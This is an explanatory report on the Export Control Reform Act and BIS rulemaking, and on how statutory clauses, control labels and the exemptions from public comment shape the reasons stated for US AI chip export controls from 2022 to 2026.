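# How the Export Control Reform Act shapes the stated reasons for US AI chip controls

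## What are AI chip controls, and where are their reasons stated?

AI chip controls are US government rules that bar companies from sending certain advanced computer chips to certain countries or customers without an export license. Most of these chips are data center processors, such as Nvidia's H200, that developers use to train and run AI models. An export license is government permission to ship specified goods to a specified buyer. Most American exports don't need one.

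The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the chip controls and issues the licenses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), the State Department licenses munitions, the Treasury administers sanctions, and Commerce covers some defense articles and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. AI chips are dual-use because the same processor can rank products for an online shop or simulate a weapon. BIS keeps its requirements in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It imposes or changes a control for exporters in general by publishing a rule that amends the EAR.

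### How a control works

A typical chip control combines a technical threshold, a list of destinations and a license review policy, which is the standard officials use to decide applications. All three appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January 15 rule that made it easier to sell some chips to China.

Under that rule, a chip qualifies for the easier treatment if its "total processing performance" (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is roughly the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that fall under both limits. A separate threshold, in entry 3A090 of BIS's list of controlled items, determines whether a chip needs a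 license at all.

The destinations are China (which includes Hong Kong for US export control purposes) and Macau. The easier treatment covers only shipments that leave from the United States. The older, stricter policy still applies to shipments of the same chip to China from a third country, and to sales to customers outside China that have a Chinese parent company. The EAR sort countries into groups for many purposes, and the group that matters most here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

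BIS moved the qualifying chips from a "presumption of denial" to "case-by-case" review. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a license unless the applicant gives them grounds to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application without presuming refusal. The applicant must now certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, that its shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips before export. The license requirement did not change, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

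Some controls depend on what the buyer will do with the chip, wherever the buyer is. BIS adopted one in November 2026 for data centers that rent out computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center supplying more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or another D:5 country. About 570 chips at the January ceiling would reach that total.

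### The statute behind the rules

The legal authority for the AI chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The modern system of export controls began in 1940, when Congress let the President control exports of military equipment. The Congressional Research Service traces the system's three traditional purposes to an act of 1949: protecting the domestic economy from shortages, furthering foreign policy and guarding national security. The Export Administration Act of 1979 later became the basis for dual-use controls, but it had an expiration date and lapsed for the last time in 2001. For the next 17 years, presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives them wide economic powers during such emergencies. Congress ended this reliance on emergency powers with ECRA, which became law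 on August 13, 2018, as part of the annual defense bill. ECRA repealed the 1979 act, has no expiration date, and states the purposes for which the government may control exports.

### The main chip rules, 2022 to 2026

Most of the entries below come from BIS's own notices. The details of three entries come from law firms' summaries: Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) and, for the May 2026 guidance, Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Several entries are interim final rules, which take legal effect before the public has commented.

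- October 7, 2022: BIS restricts China's access to advanced chips and to the means of making them.
- October 17, 2023: BIS releases two further rules, one on advanced chips and supercomputers and one on chipmaking equipment.
- December 2, 2024: BIS extends the controls to high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor) and to more foreign-made items.
- January 13, 2025: The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controls the weights of some AI models, the learned numbers that make a model work.
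- January 16, 2025: BIS publishes due diligence procedures for the factories that make and package chips, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 15, 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for H200-class chips bound for China and Macau.
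- May 31, 2026: BIS issues guidance that Chinese-owned companies outside China still need a license to receive advanced chips.
- July 10, 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gives the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies license-free access to advanced computing items.
- November 19, 2026: BIS restricts remote access through data centers, adds license requirements for five countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

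### Where the reasons appear

When BIS changes the EAR, it publishes an explanation, called the preamble, followed by the amendments. The preamble usually contains a short summary, a background section with the agency's reasons, a description of each amendment, and standard paragraphs on legal authority and procedure. The phrase "For the reasons stated in the preamble" then introduces the amendments. Only the amendments are legally binding, but lawyers and officials use the preamble to interpret them.

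A rule's preamble may explain its purpose only briefly. The January 2026 rule fills six pages of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, but its opening justification is two sentences about keeping American technological superiority and leadership in AI. Nearly everything else covers conditions and procedure. The EAR also assign each control a "reason for control," such as National Security or Regional Stability, but this is a category, not an explanation of why the control is needed. The January rule amended the section on Regional Stability.

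A preamble can leave out a well-known part of a policy, as well as forecasts about AI. On the day the January rule took effect, President Trump signed a proclamation putting a 25% duty on chips such as the H200 that pass through the United States on their way to foreign customers. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, reads the rule and the proclamation as jointly carrying out Trump's December 2025 announcement that Nvidia could sell to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The rule's preamble doesn't mention the duty. The reason may be legal, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the proclamation taxes the chips as imports, or BIS may have thought that explaining the duty was someone else's job.

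Officials also give reasons elsewhere. BIS usually issues a press release with a major rule. Its leaders and White House staff give speeches and testify before congressional committees, where members choose the questions. Instead of publishing a rule, BIS can also send a company an "is-informed letter" saying that specified exports now need a license. Such a letter has no preamble, and outsiders generally learn the reasons in it only if the company discloses them.

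The stated reasons can differ between documents issued only days apart. In its press release of November 15, 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the new rule as closing a gap that let buyers who could not import a chip rent one in a third country. BIS made the same point in the preamble to the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), but added a list of threats that begins with weapons of mass destruction. Both documents use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" under an executive order, as BIS explained in a footnote, so the phrase is not a claim about how capable AI has become.

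### Who writes a preamble

BIS staff usually draft the rule and its preamble together. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which also help review license applications, comment on the drafts, as do National Security Council staff. Significant rules then go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a branch of the White House budget office that reviews federal regulations. In February 2026, BIS sent that office a final rule to replace parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal rulemaking. The agencies rarely publish their drafts or comments, so a reader of the finished preamble cannot tell who wanted a given sentence or what was cut.

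The November 2026 rule departed from the usual pattern. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered the rule and written it. Four days earlier, Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, had reported a long dispute inside the administration, citing six unnamed sources. By their account, Trump approved action in May, in August and again on November 5 against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held out against the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary and others. A Commerce spokesperson denied that the Treasury Secretary had confronted Lutnick. The dispute was over whether to act, and the article does not cover how anyone worded the reasons. Still, "BIS's reasons" may not be the thinking of one office, so an explanation that depends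 on the habits of BIS's own lawyers will fit some rules better than others.

### Two kinds of reason

Two kinds of reason for chip controls matter most here. The examples use an imaginary chip, the X1. Military-use reasoning justifies a control by what a foreign military does or could do with the chip, as in "China's navy uses the X1 to pick out submarines in sonar recordings." A capability forecast predicts what future AI systems will be able to do, sometimes with a date, as in "Within three years, AI systems trained on the X1 will do most scientific research better than people." The most ambitious forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

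A statement can be about the future without forecasting anything about AI. "China's navy could buy the X1 next year and use it on sonar recordings" is one example, because the software involved already exists. A single sentence can also both name a military user and predict a capability that nobody has yet, as in "Within three years, AI systems trained on the X1 will let China's navy find submarines that no human analyst could detect."

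Some sentences in real preambles are harder to classify than these. In November 2026 BIS wrote of advanced models "capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities." Whether that counts as a forecast depends on whether the models BIS had in mind already existed, which is unclear from the phrase. Any count of BIS's forecasts will depend partly on how the person counting treats such cases.

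### The puzzle

BIS's preambles to the chip rules are mostly about China's military, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance. Some officials who worked on the controls have said elsewhere that they were thinking about how powerful AI would soon become. One hypothesis is that the law explains the difference. On this view, ECRA favors military reasons, the rulemaking procedure favors claims an agency can document, and lawyers who expect a lawsuit prefer a reason a judge will recognize to a prediction that may turn out wrong.

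The hypothesis is plausible, but there are several reasons to doubt it. ECRA exempts these rules from most of the procedure that other agencies must follow, as BIS noted in the January 2026 rule, and from most court review, so the legal pressure may be weaker than it looks. The statute's wording also allows for forecasts. Other explanations have little to do with law. Officials may have wanted to avoid alarming allies, or may have disagreed about where AI was heading. They may also have meant exactly what they published, since officials can worry about both a foreign army and future AI, and the army is easier to describe in a regulation.

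## Which reasons does the Export Control Reform Act accept?

Section 4811 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (War and National Defense) lists ECRA's purposes in an eleven-clause "statement of policy." Sections 4812 and 4813 contain the main powers for carrying out that policy. Military purposes are prominent in all three sections, but Congress also included foreign policy, human rights and technological leadership, and it did not limit BIS to existing threats.

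### The eleven clauses

Under the general test in clause (1), the government may use export controls only after "full consideration" of the effect on the American economy, and "only to the extent necessary" for certain purposes. Under (1)(A), it may restrict items that "would make a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country and so harm US national security. Under (1)(B), it may restrict items to further American foreign policy "significantly" or to fulfill international obligations, so a control with a strong enough foreign policy purpose doesn't need a military purpose.

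Clause (2) lists seven purposes, (A) to (G). Under (2)(A), the longest, controls should keep items from being used for the spread of weapons of mass destruction or conventional weapons, destabilizing purchases of conventional weapons, terrorism, military programs that "could pose a threat" to the United States or its allies, or deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure. Under (2)(B), controls should preserve the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States. This standard is relative, since the country can lose its superiority even if its own forces don't get worse. Clause (2)(D) covers foreign policy, including human rights and democracy, and is the natural basis for keeping chips out of surveillance systems. Clause (2)(G) calls for controls "tailored" to core technologies that are "capable of being used to pose a serious national security threat." The other purposes are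 the defense industrial base, international commitments and the ability to operate alongside NATO forces.

Most of clause (3) is a warning about export controls, though it may seem the natural place for a forecast about AI. Congress declared that national security requires American leadership in science and technology. It added that American companies must be competitive abroad to keep that lead, and told the government to keep checking whether its controls do damage. In *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2023), Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama, urged Congress to fund an office for such checks. In *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee* (2023), he said that BIS lacked the resources to judge properly whether any of its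 controls worked.

Clauses (4) to (6) favor controls that other countries share. Under clause (6), controls that only the United States imposes are generally "less effective" when foreign suppliers widely offer the same item, and the government should limit them to protecting "specific" American interests. The Congressional Research Service notes that such unilateral controls can also put American companies at a disadvantage. Clause (6) does not forbid them, however. Kendler (2023), then a BIS assistant secretary, told the Senate Banking Committee that they are sometimes necessary, while quoting the Act to say that multilateral controls are more effective.

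Clauses (7) and (9) deal with administration and enforcement. Clause (8) requires a system flexible enough to address "new threats in the future," and clause (10) calls for a regular process to identify emerging technologies of concern. Officials could hardly carry out (8) or (10) without making predictions, though neither is a purpose for which BIS may control a chip.

Under clause (11), the government may use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the other ten. A more workable reading is that the ten clauses together limit the authority and officials must weigh them as a set, so a drafter would not be able to rely on the leadership clause and ignore the clauses about economic harm. If "all" meant every objective every time, no control would qualify. A ban on selling torture instruments, for example, does nothing for cooperation with NATO forces.

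### The powers in sections 4812 and 4813

Congress gave the President broader power over goods than over people. Under section 4812, the President must control exports of items under US jurisdiction to carry out the policy in section 4811, whatever the end use. The President's power over what Americans do covers only activities relating to specific nuclear devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons and a few other things, including "foreign military, security, or intelligence services." That last phrase was "foreign military intelligence services" when BIS issued the first chip rule in October 2022, and Congress widened it that December.

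Section 4812 also requires the President to maintain American leadership in science and technology, prevent unauthorized transfers of technology, particularly to countries that "may pose a significant threat," and strengthen the industrial base for "current and future defense requirements." The leadership duty, in 4812(b)(4), does not include the warning about competitiveness that makes up most of clause (3).

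Under section 4813, the Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items and a separate list of threatening foreign persons and end uses. Congress set no test for the item list beyond the Act's general policy. For persons and end uses, the U.S. Code refers back to (2)(A), the clause on weapons, terrorism, military programs and infrastructure. Section 4813 also authorizes notices to individual companies, which is the basis for is-informed letters, and "any other action" that is necessary to carry out the Act and otherwise lawful. That last power makes the military wording less restrictive than it looks. BIS also lists companies for human rights abuses, which (2)(A) does not mention, and a federal appeals court accepted this in 2022.

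The October 2022 rule drew on all of these powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) added advanced chips to the item list and required licenses for items going into Chinese supercomputers and for Americans who support advanced chipmaking in China. Only the listing of chips rests on a power with no military wording. To justify the restriction on Americans, BIS argued that faster chips help with the heavy computation needed to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles, and that the restriction was therefore consistent with ECRA. The statute's wording visibly shaped this stated reason. Because a single preamble introduced the whole package, it would have contained weapons language even if officials had chosen the chips for other reasons.

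None of these three sections requires BIS to explain in writing why an item belongs on the list. The Commerce Department must keep the public "appropriately apprised" of changes in policy and regulations, which means it must announce them. Another part of section 4813 requires much more for certain exports to a country that supports terrorism. At least 30 days before licensing such an export, the government must give Congress an analysis of its likely effect on that country's military capabilities and on the relative strength of the country's neighbors.

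### What carried over from the 1979 Act

The military-potential test dates back at least to the Export Administration Act of 1979, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix—War and National Defense*. In 2018 Congress changed only "goods and technology" to "items" in the test. It also kept the foreign policy ground almost unchanged, along with the requirements to consider the economy and to go no further than necessary. It dropped the third ground in the 1979 declaration, protecting the domestic economy from shortages and from inflation caused by foreign demand.

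Congress had the Soviet Union in mind for much of the time the test existed. From 1985 to 1993 the old act included a finding that sensitive technology had significantly strengthened the Soviet bloc's military industry. The military-potential test applied to countries as well as goods. The President used it to decide which countries belonged on the list of controlled countries, under a provision later numbered section 4604 in the U.S. Code.

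ECRA changed the structure of export control law more than the test for imposing controls. The 1979 act had separate sections for national security, foreign policy and short supply controls, while section 4812 of ECRA gives one power to control items for every purpose in the policy statement. Shannon Moloney's law review comment *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (2025) also finds more detail about national security threats in (2)(A) than in the old act. Still, the law firm Akin Gump (2018) concluded soon after ECRA passed that it "essentially codifies" BIS's practices as they had developed since 1979. A drafter in 2022 might therefore have written about military potential because the Act mentions it, or out of habit, because BIS had been writing about it for four decades.

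### Does the Act require present military use?

The Export Control Reform Act accepts reasons based on predictions. A license application concerns a shipment that has not yet happened, so any judgment about what the item "would" contribute is a prediction. The Act's phrase "military potential" also covers what a country could become able to do, and Congress set no limit on how far ahead officials may look.

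The Act's phrases call for different degrees of confidence. "Would make a significant contribution," in (1)(A), suggests that officials should think the contribution likely. "Could pose a threat," in (2)(A), is weaker, but it describes the foreign military program, and the item must still be "for use in" that program. "Capable of being used," in (2)(G), is the loosest because it describes the technology and needs no identified user, but it appears in a clause meant to keep controls narrow.

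The act uses "would" in (1)(A) but "could" in section 4813, which requires licenses for items that "could make a significant contribution" to the military potential of a country that supports terrorism. If Congress chose the weaker verb in section 4813 on purpose, then (1)(A) requires more than a possibility. But the choice may not have been deliberate, since the 1979 act already had "could" in its findings and "would" in its declaration of policy, in otherwise very similar sentences.

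BIS has published predictions under these laws. Its Entity List names foreign companies and other parties that cannot receive American goods without a license. BIS can list a party that "poses a significant risk of being or becoming involved" in harmful activities if "specific and articulable facts" support that judgment. In October 2018, eleven weeks after ECRA became law, BIS listed the Chinese memory chip maker Fujian Jinhua, saying it might become involved in activities that "could have a negative impact" on national security. Moloney thinks the underlying concern was most likely the long-term survival of American chip manufacturing, which is only distantly related to a foreign military threat.

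In the October 2022 preamble, BIS quoted an intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile over the next decade. That forecast was about warheads and came from the intelligence agencies, but quoting it shows that the drafters were willing to look a decade ahead when they had a source.

### A five-year forecast under the Act

Suppose BIS wanted to justify a chip control with the sentence "AI systems trained on these chips may give a decisive advantage within five years." Suppose also that the advantage would be a general lead in science and industry for China.

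| Provision | What it calls for | How the forecast fares |
|---|---|---|
| 4811(2)(G) | Focus on core technologies "capable of being used" to pose a serious threat | Fits directly, if BIS can explain the threat |
| 4811(3), opening, and 4812(b)(4) | American technological leadership | Fits directly |
| 4811(1)(B) and (2)(D) | Foreign policy | Fits if preventing such a lead is an American foreign policy aim |
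| 4811(8) and (10) | Flexibility for new threats, attention to emerging technologies | Supports looking ahead but supplies no purpose |
| 4811(1)(A) | Restricting significant contributions to military potential | Needs a military link and a firmer verb than "may" |
| 4811(2)(A) | Keeping items out of listed end uses | Needs a link to a military program or another listed use |
| 4811(2)(B) | Preserving qualitative military superiority | Needs a military link, but no present use |
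| 4811(1), opening | Considering economic impact, going no further than necessary | Counts against: the costs are immediate and the benefit uncertain |
| 4811(3), remainder | Keeping American companies competitive | Counts against: lost sales may strengthen foreign rivals |
| 4811(6) | Limiting unilateral controls | Counts against if buyers can easily get similar chips elsewhere |

The leadership clause both supports and weakens the forecast as a reason for controls. If China could gain a decisive lead from the chips, selling them threatens American leadership. But refusing to sell them can threaten it too, because, as Wolf warned the House subcommittee, foreign competitors can use the sales American companies lose to out-innovate them. The forecast sharpens this conflict because the lost sales begin at once, while any benefit comes years later. An official who expected a "decisive" advantage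 would answer that preventing it is worth a few years of lost revenue. How persuasive that answer is depends almost entirely on how likely the advantage is, and the forecast gives no probability, only the word "may."

Foreign chipmakers could also catch up within the five-year horizon. Clause (6) concerns items that are already "widely available," so a possible future competitor does not trigger it. But a control that slows China for only two of those years might not prevent the advantage, and BIS would have trouble calling the control necessary under clause (1).

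A small edit would remove many of these difficulties: "Within five years, AI systems trained on these chips would let China's military launch cyberattacks faster than American defenders could respond." This names a military contribution, meets the relative standard of military superiority and probably describes a threatening military program. It is still a capability forecast with a date, so the Act gives a drafter a reason to add a military user but little reason to delete the prediction. However, the edit commits BIS to a particular use that officials may never have had in mind, and to saying "would" when they believed only "may."

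### Reasons for control and the Regional Stability label

The Bureau of Industry and Security turns these broad purposes into shorter labels, which the EAR call reasons for control. The label helps determine which destinations require a license, how officials review applications and which exceptions an exporter can use. The labels in the bureau's *Control Policy*, part 742 of the EAR, include National Security, Regional Stability, Missile Technology and Nuclear Nonproliferation. Another label, Short Supply, covers items such as western red cedar logs and horses exported by sea. One item can have several labels.

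The National Security section of part 742 repeats the military-potential test almost word for word. It adds that items with this label generally also appear on the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. The Regional Stability section cites foreign policy instead. According to the eCFR's *Regional stability*, the online text of that section, BIS maintains these controls to support the US policy of keeping regions stable, and the United States is the only country that maintains them.

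In 2022 BIS gave the new chip controls the Regional Stability (RS) label. In the rule's preamble, it linked the choice to "immediate concerns" about China's "demonstrated intent and ability" to use the chips in harmful ways. Those concerns explain why BIS wanted a control, but they would have justified a National Security label equally well. BIS gave a better clue later in the preamble, when it called the measure a "new unilateral RS control" and promised to replace it with multilateral controls if one of the international groups adopted them. The chips were not on an agreed international list, and BIS did not want to wait until they were.

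An agreed list would have been hard to get. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Wolf told both committees that membership gives Russia a veto. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar Chip Controls* (2023) quotes Kendler saying that Russia had "hampered" updates to the group's controls on emerging technologies, although the head of the group's secretariat still hoped for some agreement that year. BIS also cited urgency in 2022 when it declined to treat the chipmaking equipment in the rule as Section 1758 technology, a designation that would have required a comment period first.

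The labels do not reliably show whether a control is shared with other countries or unilateral. In a September 2024 rule on quantum and chipmaking items, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added license requirements under both National Security and Regional Stability, after what it called "extensive discussions with international partners." Some chipmaking tools now have both labels. BIS has also moved requirements between sections of its regulations. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, describes one chip requirement that began in 2023 as a restriction on end users and moved into the Regional Stability section in January 2025. A control's label is therefore weak evidence of what officials feared when they adopted it.

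Regional Stability could nonetheless accommodate a control defined by what AI can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted such a control for model weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The control did not cover a model trained with less computing than needed to match the best openly published model on widely used benchmarks. This cutoff depended on capability and did not refer to an army or a weapon. The control was still in the eCFR's Regional Stability section in June 2026, more than a year after BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

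BIS still had to consider military effects under the Regional Stability label. The general review standard for Regional Stability has officials ask whether an export "could contribute directly or indirectly" to a country's military capabilities in a way that would upset a region's military balance. BIS wrote a more specific review policy for chips, but the general standard also refers to the chip paragraph. "Could contribute directly or indirectly" is a much looser test than "would make a significant contribution," so BIS can rely more on predictions, as long as they are about military power.

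### Steering or permission?

The case that ECRA steers drafters toward military language is strongest when its sections are read together. A paragraph about weapons and armies can satisfy the military-potential test, several of the purposes in clause (2), the limits on controlling Americans' activities and the test for listed end uses. A drafter who instead cites a general lead in AI has to rely on foreign policy, on the loose wording of (2)(G), or on a leadership clause that is also an argument against controls. The military justification is easier to defend, and a drafter who had to get a long rule through several departments might choose it for that reason alone.

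Wolf reads the Act as much more permissive. Wolf told the Senate committee that Congress did not define the national security objectives for items outside the traditional international lists, and gave the executive branch broad authority to pursue such objectives "however defined." In *Kevin Wolf Testimony* (2021), Wolf had already included "technology leadership objectives" among the modern issues that go beyond traditional nonproliferation, and argued that the United States was almost alone in having the legal authority to address them through export controls. Wolf publicly supported ECRA's passage, but the Act's wording also supports this reading. The Act does not define "national security," as Moloney also points out, and its clauses on foreign policy and leadership are broadly worded.

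The two readings are compatible, because a statute can permit an open forecast and still make a military reason easier to write. Wolf's description of the 2022 rule fits both. The rule's stated bases were weapons, military modernization and human rights, but it covered "essentially commercial items" several stages earlier in the supply chain than the items export controls usually cover. Wolf still counted the preamble among the clearest statements of the government's broader strategic aims. The gap between the stated reasons and the policy may have looked smaller to a specialist than it does to an outsider.

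In the 2022 preamble, BIS wrote that advanced computing systems "are being used" by China to speed up military decisions, design weapons and monitor citizens. The Act requires only that an item "would" contribute to military potential, or that a technology be "capable of" being used in a threatening way, so a prediction would have been enough. The drafters probably had some reason beyond the Act for citing present use. They may have wanted to persuade allies or guard against lawsuits, or this may have been the evidence they had.

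## How do rules take effect without prior comment?

BIS can put a chip control into effect on the day it releases the text and invite comments afterwards. Congress exempted export controls from the rulemaking procedure that most federal agencies must follow, so BIS does not have to defend its reasons publicly before a rule takes effect. It still has to explain its reasons in a few cases, mostly to other parts of the government.

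### The ordinary procedure

Regulations generally start with an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process*. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how an agency then turns the act into rules. For a typical rule, the steps are:

1. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, citing its legal authority and giving the proposed text or a description of the issues.
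2. Anyone may send written comments. Under the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (1993), the public should usually have at least 60 days.
3. The agency considers the comments. Courts expect it to answer the significant ones.
4. The agency publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose.
5. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later.

A company harmed by the rule can then sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency's reasoning was arbitrary.

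An agency that expected public comments on a proposed rule would have some reason to choose a justification that outsiders couldn't easily dispute. Suppose BIS had to propose a control on an imaginary chip, the X1, and justified it by predicting that AI systems trained on the X1 would outdo most scientists within three years. The chip's maker could hire experts to dispute the date, and BIS would have to answer them in print. If BIS wrote instead that China's navy was using the X1 to find submarines, the maker would have little to say, because the best evidence would probably be classified.

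### What Congress removed

The Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't have to follow the usual rulemaking procedure for most chip controls. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act from sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of Title 5. Section 553 contains the rulemaking procedure, and sections 701 through 706 provide for court review. The exceptions to the exemption concern penalties for violators, who still get a hearing. The exemption doesn't cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders can still request documents about a rule, though agencies can withhold classified material and much of their internal deliberation.

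The exemption lets BIS skip the comment period without having to justify doing so. Other agencies must usually find "good cause," such as an emergency.

The 1979 act had the same exemption, but Congress also stated its intent, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, that export controls appear in proposed form "to the extent practicable," with a "meaningful opportunity for public comment before taking effect." Section 4821 has no equivalent to even this nonbinding statement. In 2018 Congress required comment for only one class of technologies.

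The exemption from section 553 also removes the APA's requirement to state a rule's basis and purpose. Agencies still include preambles partly because the Office of the Federal Register's format rules require one that explains the rule's basis and purpose to readers who aren't experts. An agency can meet that standard in a few sentences, as BIS did in January 2026.

### The foreign-affairs exemption

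In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security claimed two exemptions from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) for its new rule. The first is in ECRA, and the Bureau said it "provides sufficient authority." The Bureau added that the rule was "independently exempt" because it involved a military or foreign affairs function of the United States. This second exemption was in the APA long before ECRA passed, and any agency can use it.

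The foreign-affairs exemption may give BIS a reason to name a foreign rival in a rule's preamble. A preamble about China's army makes it obvious that the rule concerns military or foreign affairs, while one about the future of AI in general might not. The exemption gives BIS no reason to avoid predictions, though, because a forecast could also satisfy it. "China may gain a decisive lead in AI within five years" is plainly about foreign affairs. But BIS gains little from this exemption if ECRA's own exemption already covers the whole rule. The foreign-affairs exemption is useful mainly when BIS relies on another statute as well, since ECRA's exemption covers only functions exercised under ECRA.

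### The comment requirement for emerging technologies

One part of ECRA does require public comment. Under Section 1758 (section 4817 in the U.S. Code), the President must run a regular interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies." In the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, a technology must be "essential to the national security of the United States" and not already belong to certain categories of controlled "critical technologies." Officials must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread. They can use classified intelligence, but the process must "include a notice and comment period." Commerce then sets the controls and, with some exceptions, must at least require a license for exports to countries under an arms embargo, including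 China.

Congress also asked for forecasts in Section 1758, more openly than anywhere else in the Act. It told the Commerce Department to have an advisory committee identify technologies "that may be developed over a period of 5 years or 10 years." A drafter who wanted to base a chip control on where AI was heading would find the most helpful language in this section, the only part of the Act with a comment period.

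BIS issued the October 2022 rule outside Section 1758. It justified this for the chipmaking equipment by citing the "urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions," but gave no matching explanation for the chips. It may not have needed one, because Section 1758 excludes items that BIS controls for Regional Stability, the label it was giving to both the chips and the equipment. BIS could also use its general power to control items.

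Urgency did not fully justify skipping prior comment. Section 1758 allows "interim controls," including by "informing a person that a license is required for export," so BIS could perhaps have stopped the most worrying shipments that way while the public commented. The text is unclear, however, because it provides interim controls for technologies that the process has identified, and the comment period is part of identifying them.

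### Does urgency favor evidence of present conduct?

An agency that says it can't wait for comments may feel it has to show that the harm has already begun, since a harm five years away would seem to leave 60 days for comment. The 2022 preamble fits this idea quite well. BIS tied its immediate action on the chips to China's "demonstrated intent and ability" to misuse them, and used the same phrase about chipmaking equipment just before the sentence about urgent need. Both times, BIS justified acting quickly by pointing to something China was already doing.

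However, a distant harm can also justify acting quickly. A chip that a Chinese company buys during the comment period can train AI models for years, and publishing a proposal would give buyers a reason to stock up before the rule took effect. BIS could have justified an immediate rule with a forecast that chips sold in 2022 would help build the AI systems of 2027.

BIS did not legally have to show urgency, because ECRA's exemption from prior comment applies whether or not a rule is urgent. The timing of the 2022 rule suggests that some controls were more urgent than others. The equipment controls took effect on October 7, and the main chip controls followed on October 21. By then, letters to Nvidia and AMD had already restricted sales of their most powerful chips to China for almost two months.

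The claim of urgency probably helps explain why BIS wrote about present conduct, but it does much less to explain why BIS would leave out a forecast. The preamble could have described what China's military was doing in 2022 and then added a paragraph on future AI without weakening the claim of urgency.

### What BIS did not have to answer

Under an interim final rule, exporters must comply while BIS is still taking comments. BIS expected the October 2022 rule to produce 1,700 more license applications a year. It took comments until December 12, more than two months after the first controls took effect, and answered many of them only when it issued the next round of rules in October 2023. Even if someone had found a flaw in BIS's reasoning on the first day, the rule would still have applied for that whole year.

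BIS sometimes plans to change a rule before its comment period ends. Trade associations complained to President Biden, in a letter published by the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC, 2025), that the administration was about to modify and expand a December 2024 chip rule that was still open for comment.

An agency that skips the proposal can also skip an analysis of the rule's effects on small businesses. The Regulatory Flexibility Act normally requires the agency to publish this analysis, including why it is considering the rule and what the rule's objectives are. But the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for that act limits the term "rule" to one for which the agency publishes a general notice of proposed rulemaking. BIS published no such notice in 2022, so it prepared no analysis. The analysis would hardly have forced BIS to discuss the future of AI, but BIS would have had to state its reasons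 in one more document, for readers with a financial interest in checking them.

### Explanations for the White House and Congress

Section 4821 does not exempt BIS from presidential orders. Under Executive Order 12866, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in the White House budget office reviews significant rules. The order directs agencies to identify the problem they want to address and assess how serious it is. They should also consider alternatives, conclude that the benefits justify the costs, and rely on "the best reasonably obtainable" scientific, technical, economic and other information. The Center for Effective Government, a watchdog group, said that agencies must send OIRA a statement of need and an assessment of costs and benefits with each significant rule. For the most expensive rules, they must quantify the benefits as far as possible.

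An agency can still rely on forecasts under OIRA review. An estimate of costs and benefits is itself a forecast, and the "best reasonably obtainable" evidence about AI in 2030 may be an expert's guess. BIS would struggle to put a dollar value on either preventing a decisive Chinese lead in AI or delaying Chinese missile design. OIRA review therefore pushes an agency to give more complete reasons, but does not obviously favor military ones.

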